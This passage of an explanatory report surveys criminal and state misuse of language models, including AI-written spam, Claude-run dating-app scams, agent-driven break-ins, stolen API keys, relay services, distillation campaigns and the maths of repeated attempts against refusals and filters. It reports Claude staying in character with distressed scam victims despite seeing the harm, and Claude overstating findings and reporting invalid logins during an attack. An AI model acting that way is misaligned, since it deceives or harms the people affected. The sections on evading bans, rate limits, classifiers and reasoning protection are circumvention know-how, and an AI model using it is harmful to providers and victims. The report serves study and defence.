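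Most of this evidence comes from the model providers. A provider can read what an abuser asked its model to do, but it often can't see what happened afterwards, and outsiders can't check its records. Security companies study the tools and the victims' systems, but they don't see the provider's logs. The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes its examples as the most notable and warns that they aren't typical.

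### A different text for every target

The best-documented spam case was reported by a security company rather than the model provider. *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025 by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, describes a program that posted advertisements in the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites, offering a dubious service to improve their position in search results.

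AkiraBot copied some text from each site and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with an outline of the message. The model then wrote a short advertisement that mentioned the site's own business. Traditional spam repeats the same wording, so a filter can learn to block it, but AkiraBot's wording changed every time. Conventional software did the rest, including getting past the tests that websites use to keep bots out. The human operator chose a list of sites and how many to target at once.

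SentinelLABS found archives of the program's files, including logs that listed more than 420,000 targeted websites across all versions. The January 2025 archives recorded over 80,000 successful submissions and about 11,000 failures. A logged success means only that the program delivered a message, not that anyone read it or bought anything.

Every version of the program used one of two OpenAI keys. OpenAI disabled the key involved after SentinelLABS shared its research. In its statement, OpenAI didn't mention having detected the abuse earlier.

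Fraudsters have automated whole conversations. Anthropic found that a China-based app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for further messages with coins they bought in the app.

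If each message took one request, the operation averaged about 117 requests a minute, far below even the lowest of Anthropic's standard rate limits.

The studio still recruited paid workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do. It mixed their profiles with the artificial ones at a ratio of about one to three. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the workers to send.

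Claude's refusals did almost nothing to stop the scheme. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. In a few sampled exchanges, some with users who disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts. It says most of them belonged to known proxy networks, which is why its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts of this kind. All public information about the case comes from Anthropic.

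OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a dating scam that targeted young men in Indonesia and very likely operated from Cambodia. Social media advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating agency. Targets received both automated replies and messages from human scammers on Telegram, and the scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate. A person posing as a "mentor" then pressed the target to make larger and larger payments. OpenAI calls the combination of automated and manual work unusual.

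The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. It had the same problem with another Cambodian network, which it describes in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). That investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, since a messaging company can notice scam messages that look harmless to the model's provider. Some of the network's conversations mentioned debts, detention and attempts to escape, so some of the people running the scam may have been trafficking victims.

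### Volume without an audience

Producing text in bulk has been less effective for political propaganda. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which used Claude to write stories and rewrite real ones with a political slant. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Most of the content got little visible response from real readers. The sites were meant to look independent, but they shared hosting, which helped investigators connect them to one operator.

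OpenAI saw a similar pattern in its February 2026 cases. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the text. Some operators have also tried to automate distribution. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and interactions on several social media platforms.

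Other operators have relied on people to write the content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Much of what it published appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

### Malware that calls a model

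In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team described malicious programs that send requests to a language model while they run. One prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that security software would be less likely to recognise it. The program was still experimental and had shown no ability to break into a victim's computer. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

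Russian military hackers had already deployed another program against targets in Ukraine. It used an open-weight model on a public hosting service to write the commands for collecting documents from the infected computer. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported the same program that July, so the evidence doesn't depend on one company's account. People still chose the targets and got the program onto the targets' computers.

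A year later, Google found the technique again while investigating stolen cloud accounts. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one intruder installed a hidden program that sent instructions to a model, which generated the commands needed to carry them out. The program then ran those commands.

Unlike ordinary malware, malware that relies on a hosted model leaves a record with the provider every time it sends a request, and it loses some of its abilities if the provider cuts off its access.

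An attacker can keep that weakness out of the malware by using the model beforehand. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its tools and rebuilt any that were detected. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and work through a task in many steps. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine these workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Part of this account has outside support, because Microsoft described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

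### Break-ins by agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the case that drew most attention to agents. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in September and investigated over the following ten days, banning the accounts as it did so.

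Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude slowed the attackers down by overstating what it had found and sometimes reporting login details that didn't work.

The estimate came from the company whose product did the work, and some researchers urge caution because independent validation is limited, according to the training company AI CERTs. The share of steps the model performed is also a poor measure of how much the attack depended on it. If an agent makes 900 routine checks and a person makes 100 decisions, the agent has done 90% of the steps, but the attack may still depend on the person.

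Anthropic's 2026 report says this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The table shows four of the report's cases.

| Attacker | Scale | What people did | What limited the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | Careless security exposed some of their own systems |
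| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations targeted | Built the workflows and took part in some break-ins | Hands-on work only against victims in China |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Directed the agents and built tools with Claude | No confirmed internal access to the other 28 |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Set the scope for each target | Never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |

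The attackers relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting outdated software. Agents made it easier to apply these methods to many targets at once. In the 34-hour theft, agents did nearly all the work. The Chinese-speaking group also ran 13 agents on a schedule, without supervision, to collect public military and government material.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the stolen data into money. More automation didn't always mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

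These cases mark a change from the year before. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that the people it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. But the two companies chose which cases to report, so the comparison can't measure how common agent-driven attacks have become.

Anthropic gives few details of how it noticed each break-in. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic says it found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The figure does not include abusers the company failed to catch.

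### How thieves get other people's access

Attackers need paid accounts to automate abuse, and many use someone else's. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking for the unauthorised use of hosted models through stolen credentials or exposed systems. It published the first documented cases in mid-2024.

At first, thieves used models that the victim had already switched on. CyberInsider, describing Sysdig's later findings, reported that they soon learned to switch on models themselves. Anyone who controls a company's cloud account may be able to switch on models even if the company has never used one. Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests in one day in July 2024 and estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day.

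Losses on that scale had occurred by 2026. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The report found charges above $100,000 in one day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access, as quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute.

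The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Google compares the crime to cryptojacking, in which thieves mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Cryptojacking runs up costs gradually, while LLMjacking can do so within hours. (TechRadar writes of six-figure bills in minutes, but the passages it quotes from Google don't support that.)

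Many keys are exposed by accident when developers write them into programs and publish the programs, forgetting that anyone can read them. Thieves search for these keys automatically. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and passwords. The French-speaking activist built a tool that searched public software packages for keys and checked whether they still worked.

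Attackers can find leaked access keys within minutes. GBHackers (2025) describes an experiment in which the security company Entro Labs deliberately published working keys for Amazon's cloud service. Attackers began probing the keys after an average of 17 minutes, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

Other thieves look for AI systems that their owners have connected to the internet without proper protection. Techzine reported that the security company Pillar Security set up decoys and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar traced the campaign to three connected groups that together found open systems, tested them and sold access.

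### The resale market

Google found the same division of labour. Some criminals specialise in breaking into cloud accounts, and others run services that pool stolen keys and sell access to them. These services, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", send each customer's request through one of the pooled keys, track usage and hide where the request came from.

Since the victims pay for the models, a seller can charge very little. One service sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and left one company with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, it would take nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the company's loss.

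Some customers of this market become victims too. Anthropic investigated a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers.

Criminals have also begun to sell tools that run on stolen keys. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller offering an agent that searches computers for security weaknesses, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). The buyer supplies a list of targets and stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and can limit how much of the victims' money the agent spends.

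The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Bitsight couldn't verify this, but argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were real. A stolen key normally gives access to the same model as a paid one, so Pogorelec's claim that running on stolen keys sidesteps the provider's safety training is doubtful in general. A stolen key would give a thief something extra only if its owner had special permissions, which some attackers in Anthropic's report were looking for.

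The most prominent legal action against this trade is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It accused the group of collecting customers' credentials from public sources and using them to access OpenAI's image models on Microsoft's cloud service. Members allegedly altered what the service could do and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

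Microsoft divides the group into people who built the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them to make images. A court order allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation. A lawsuit can reach the organisers of such a scheme, whereas disabling a stolen key only ends the use of that key. But Microsoft took about two months after filing the case to name the four defendants, and a thief can run up a large bill in a day.

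### Why bans and spending limits fall short

According to Anthropic, an attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, with the added cover that the activity appears to come from the owner. The owner may therefore be suspected of the attack. The people and companies attacked with the key are also victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time.

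Bans are less effective against abusers who use stolen keys. An abuser whose own account is banned loses the account and any money in it. If the provider disables a stolen key, the owner's legitimate software stops working, while the thief can move on to another key. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, using software that switched between them automatically, so its requests mixed with those of the real owners.

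Banning the people behind a scheme can also have little lasting effect. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave Claude access to researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, including virologists whose work the company considered dangerous. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

A spending limit caps each victim's loss but not the total model use a thief can obtain. If every stolen account has a limit of 500 dollars a month, a thief with 100 accounts can still use 50,000 dollars' worth a month. Each owner still benefits from the limit, losing 500 dollars instead of 100,000, but the provider may mistake the thief for 100 small customers.

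Rate limits that apply to each account separately have the same weakness. Google reports that one thief got around them by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud system. A company that has never used language models may not have set any limits for them, so Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of these services as a critical security incident.

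### Did any criminals get past refusals by repetition?

None of the criminal or state cases above shows an attacker repeating a refused request until random sampling produced a harmful answer. The attackers made thousands or even millions of requests, but they did so to get more work done.

Most of the attackers had easier ways to avoid refusals. The spammer and the dating-app studio asked for text that looked harmless, so the model had little reason to refuse. Others hid the purpose of their work from the model. The platform for virologists used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

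Open-weight models offer another way around a provider's refusals. Bitsight found that mentions of these models rose sharply on criminal forums, and that skilled members were moving to them because then no provider checks their requests or bans them. Getting commercial models to ignore their safety rules was still the most discussed topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters over the study period. The posts show that criminals are interested in defeating refusals, but not which methods they use or whether those methods work.

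The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that repetition is rare. Incident reports seldom include how many times an attacker tried the same request, and someone who got an answer on the fifth attempt might not stand out in a provider's logs. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was developing malware, but it doesn't say whether the requests that succeeded were repeats of refused ones.

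The closest case involves a company trying to copy Claude. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which techniques would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the company used those in a larger campaign. This was a search for a better method rather than repeated sampling of one request, but it shows that a well-funded organisation considered thousands of attempts worthwhile for a few successes.

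## How are models copied through their own interfaces?

The company that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests wanted to use Claude's reasoning to train its own model. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. This doesn't require the teacher's parameters, so anyone with an account can attempt it.

### What a student learns from its teacher

A harvester sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and adjusts the student's parameters so that those answers become more likely. For *N* saved answers, training tries to make this number as small as possible:

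$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *x_i* is a prompt, *y_i* is the teacher's answer to it, and *q* is the probability that the student would write exactly that answer. As before, *q* is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so each token gives the student a small correction. An answer that shows every step of a calculation gives far more corrections than one that gives only the result.

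The sum covers only the prompts that the harvester sent. A student trained on 100,000 answers about tax law gets very little practice in debugging software. Copying a teacher's general ability therefore takes prompts on many subjects and at many levels of difficulty.

Random sampling also means that one answer shows only one of the teacher's possible replies. In the first section's example, "blue" had a 67% chance of following "The sky today is". A harvester who saw only the text would need about 100 answers to estimate that chance to within nine percentage points, while an API that returns token probabilities gives the figure in one response.

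A teacher can also write the tasks or score the attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), harvesters want either good answers to train on directly or tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning.

Harvesters most value the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Anthropic tested its value by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Using summaries increased failures by nearly half, but the student still solved most of the tasks. The comparison measures what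 full reasoning adds to a summary, but measuring everything the student gained from Claude would also require its score before the training.

### Who distils with permission

Most large developers distil their own models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper service. Academics also train small models on the outputs of commercial ones for research, a practice Toner described as largely accepted.

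Distillation works the same way whether or not a company has permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines the adversarial kind as the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another model.

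### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

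MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning, and replace politically sensitive questions with ones that would pass censorship. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

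The US government made a similar accusation in April. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, described coordinated campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

Anthropic's September 2026 report contained much larger figures. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below come from those totals and assume that the campaigns dated May to July ran for all 92 days.

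| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's, but it covers a much longer period, so its daily average is only about twice as high. Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured and said the results went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

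The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost 12 times February's figure. The September report covers more companies, and Anthropic may have become better at recognising their traffic, so distillation may not have grown twelvefold.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company copied. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. At least some of those exchanges also became training data. Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges over ten days and used most of them to clean up material it had already harvested.

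The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's report. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

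OpenAI followed on 30 September. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the company first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

That is tiny compared with Anthropic's totals, but the harvesters aimed their prompts at the most valuable material. OpenAI encrypts its models' full reasoning to hide it from customers, and the harvesters got the models to reproduce it in readable form without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected.

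### Relay services

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Companies there reach it mainly through relay services, which pass requests to a model provider and hide who sent them. Some of these services run on accounts opened under false identities or on stolen keys.

A relay service has many customers, so a harvester's requests arrive mixed with unrelated ones. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February, other accounts replaced them within hours.

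Anthropic's September report gives figures for accounts but not for relay services, and the number of services can't be inferred from those figures. One network in the February disclosure ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a campaign that uses thousands of accounts may depend on only one or two suppliers.

Limits on individual accounts have so little effect because the requests are spread across so many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged roughly 860 requests a day, or less than one a minute, while the lowest of Anthropic's standard limits is 1,000 a minute. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days across 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is less than many people send by hand.

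Some relay services also save the exchanges that pass through them, without their users' knowledge, and sell them to AI companies as training data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from outside suppliers, and MiniMax set up its own relay service behind a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, so Anthropic concluded that it was meant to collect exchanges. A company that buys transcripts may never send the provider a request, so the provider has no harvesting campaign to detect.

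### How good is the evidence?

To support its accusations, Anthropic said in February that it had linked campaigns to companies through network addresses, shared payment methods and other details of the requests. According to Anthropic, some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to individual DeepSeek researchers. It said the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched the company's public product plans, and that other firms had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

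This evidence could identify a culprit, but outsiders can't check it because the records are not public. Shared relay services also make it harder to assign requests to the right company. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An error in dividing up such a pool would change the companies' totals but would not cast doubt on whether the harvesting happened.

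Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic's account gives the claim some support, since it describes Moonshot exploiting a similar weakness to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. But both companies compete with Moonshot, and AI companies exchange information about these campaigns, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

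A government advisory is of limited use as an independent check because the dates in its most specific passage can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek could not have distilled either model through its public interface by mid-2025, or used either to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

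DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have used the names R1 and V3 for the updates as well. That would partly explain the list, because some of the models on it could have contributed to the later versions. The advisory's period would still be wrong for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mistake doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but nobody can use the list to work out which models contributed to the original R1.

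The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moonshot could train on its outputs without an OpenAI account, so it had no need for a fraudulent one. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic reported that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic's report therefore doesn't confirm the agencies' claim about Fable, though the agencies may have had other sources.

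The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The scale is evidence that the companies thought the data was worth the effort, but not of how much worse their models would have been without it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the harvested data, which only the companies could do. Toner considered the evidence of Chinese distillation strong but told senators that distillation was far from the only factor in the companies' progress.

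### The replies, and the defence of common practice

CyberScoop could not immediately reach DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax for comment on Anthropic's February accusations. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusations.

In material published with their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers had already said that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model included text written by OpenAI's models. Any company that trains on recent web pages will pick up some of its competitors' outputs this way, without querying their models. If a model writes like ChatGPT, or even claims to be ChatGPT, that is therefore weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

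The dispute is partly over where "industry standard practice begins", as Fortune (2026) wrote after Anthropic's announcement. All the major developers distil, and learning from a competitor's product is normal in most industries. American AI companies are also awkwardly placed to object to a lack of permission, because they trained their own models on books without asking the authors. American judges have found that such training can be fair use, as the copyright cases in an earlier section illustrate.

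This defence justifies the training better than it justifies how the companies got access. Someone may believe that anyone should be free to train on a model's answers and still object to false identities, stolen credit cards and the use of other people's keys. The defence also doesn't excuse what happened to the accused companies' own customers. Anthropic found that requests DeepSeek had passed to Claude contained working login details for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's requests contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of its users. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests were going elsewhere.

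### Commercial harm and the safety claim

Developers give two main reasons for opposing distillation, and they depend on different evidence. The first is commercial. A competitor that can buy worked solutions from a finished model spends less on research and catches up sooner. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of output, the total would cost about $3 million at the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, or $30 million if the answers were ten times as long. Even the higher figure would be small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

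The best support for the commercial claim comes from Anthropic's experiments with student models. Besides the programming result, Anthropic reports that distillation significantly improved the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. These experiments measure what a student can learn but not how many customers the teacher's owner loses. In the short term, harvesters who pay for access add to the owner's income.

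CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, at a time when AI is beginning to speed up its own development.

The second reason is safety. In February, Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that such models had in practice lacked safeguards proportionate to their abilities.

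The first part of this claim follows from how distillation works. A student model learns from the exchanges the harvester chose. If nearly all of these are about programming, they contain few refusals of harmful requests, so the student gets little training in refusing. Classifiers don't transfer at all, because they are not part of the teacher model.

Dangerous abilities might still transfer. Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with biological or cyber threats even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. Its explanation is that general reasoning carries over from one field to another. This is the most important finding for the safety claim, but Anthropic's report doesn't give the size of the effect.

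Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu set out to copy American models' skill at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. It first tried Claude Fable. When Fable's safeguards interfered, Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

A distilled model is not necessarily unsafe. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers of its own, and a company that has never distilled anything can release a model with neither. Developers choose whether to include safeguards, while distillation affects how capable the model is and how soon it arrives. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation actually contributes to the threat before they restrict access to models. If a Chinese model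 would have reached the same ability two months later without distillation, preventing distillation would delay it by two months.

The accusers also have their own interests. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic paired its February disclosure with a renewed call for stronger export controls on chips. Anthropic argued that Chinese progress that looks home-grown depends partly on American models, so it doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

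### What the defences do

In the joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, and act on them. The agencies also recommend that companies share what they find with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look small on each. Finally, they recommend that companies subtly alter answers to suspected harvesters to make them less useful as training data.

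A customer who wrongly receives altered answers may not notice and could build a product or a research result on them, whereas one who is wrongly blocked gets an error message and can complain.

OpenAI banned the accounts involved in its July case, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the flaw that had exposed the hidden reasoning. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August, and OpenAI says other developers' models have that weakness too.

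On 12 October, Anthropic described its countermeasures, one set of which restricts who can use Claude's reasoning and how. The limit on editing earlier parts of a conversation, discussed under prefills, applies to API accounts created after 31 August 2026. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. According to an Anthropic help page, on four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. If a customer sends the reasoning from any other account, the API drops it without an error message, and the next answer may be slower and use more tokens.

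Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, or fewer than 1,000 in a million. If harvesters sent another 1,000 requests and the classifier caught 900 of them, about half of the flagged requests could still be legitimate.

Anthropic lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, so honest customers pay for some requests blocked by mistake. These charges are usually small. A blocked request with 10,000 tokens of input would cost 4 cents at Opus 5.5's input price, so the interruption is likely to matter more than the bill. The charge doesn't deter a harvester who uses a stolen key, because the key's owner pays it.

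Anthropic says early evidence suggests that harvesters now collect about 90% to 99% less data. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports a 10- to 100-fold fall in a narrower measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". That measure leaves out ordinary answers and summaries of reasoning, which harvesters can still collect. In Anthropic's experiment, these were enough for a student model to score 71.8%.

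The figure also can't include extraction that Anthropic doesn't recognise. Suppose that harvesters used to extract 100 units of reasoning, all visible to Anthropic, and now extract 20, of which 15 come from a method it hasn't noticed. Anthropic would measure a 95% fall when the real fall was 80%.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away paid requests totalling trillions of tokens. At Opus 5.5's standard prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $4 million and $20 million, depending on the mix of input and output. Giving up this revenue suggests that Anthropic has some reason to believe its own warnings about these customers, although it may be protecting much larger future sales.

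How long the reduction lasts will depend on methods that harvesters haven't tried yet. Anthropic's classifier has stopped several new methods, but OpenAI faced one that it called novel, and that campaign ended nearly four weeks after the first activity. A company that can't get Claude's reasoning can also harvest a less protected model, as Zhipu did, so Anthropic has urged other developers and hosting services to build similar defences.

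## Which safeguards in the model and its filters hold up against many attempts?

Some safeguards only raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, while others put certain answers out of reach. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request on 1% of attempts, so an attacker has an even chance of getting one within about 69. The provider then adds a filter that blocks 99% of harmful answers. If the filter's misses are random and independent, *p* falls to 0.01% and an even chance takes about 6,900 attempts. For a filter that blocks a share *c* of harmful answers, the number is:

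$$k_{50\%} \approx \frac{0.69}{p\,(1-c)}$$

A program sending 1,000 requests a minute would make 6,900 attempts in seven minutes. If the filter recognises the harmful content every time, *c* is 1 and no number of attempts is enough.

A filter would also have a 99% block rate if it always caught the answers to 99 requests out of 100 and never caught the answers to the remaining one. An attacker who wants the answer to that one request still needs only 69 attempts. The average block rate therefore doesn't show how well a filter withstands repetition. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that repeating near-identical requests, sampling varied ones and adapting to earlier replies all produce different curves of success against number of attempts.

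A safeguard that makes every *p* 100 times smaller can reduce the success rate across a whole collection of requests by much less than a factor of 100. After 10,000 attempts, the protected model has about the same success rate as the unprotected one after 100. If the success rate follows the earlier power law with an exponent of 0.3, the safeguard lowers a 95% success rate after 10,000 attempts only to about 82%.

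Feng and colleagues propose measuring this kind of protection more directly, by predicting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In the earlier example, where a model answered 50% of requests within 100 attempts and α was 0.4, reaching 90% takes about 5,600 attempts. The safeguard would raise that to 560,000. If a safeguard blocked more than a tenth of the requests on every attempt, the success rate would never reach 90%.

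### Fixing the randomness

If a provider removes the randomness from sampling, the same prompt always gets the same answer, so repeating it gains an attacker nothing. But the attacker can reword the request, and each wording has its own fixed answer. If one wording in 100 gets a harmful answer, an attacker who keeps trying new wordings still needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of getting one. This is why a temperature of 0 gave limited protection in Hughes and colleagues' experiment with altered requests.

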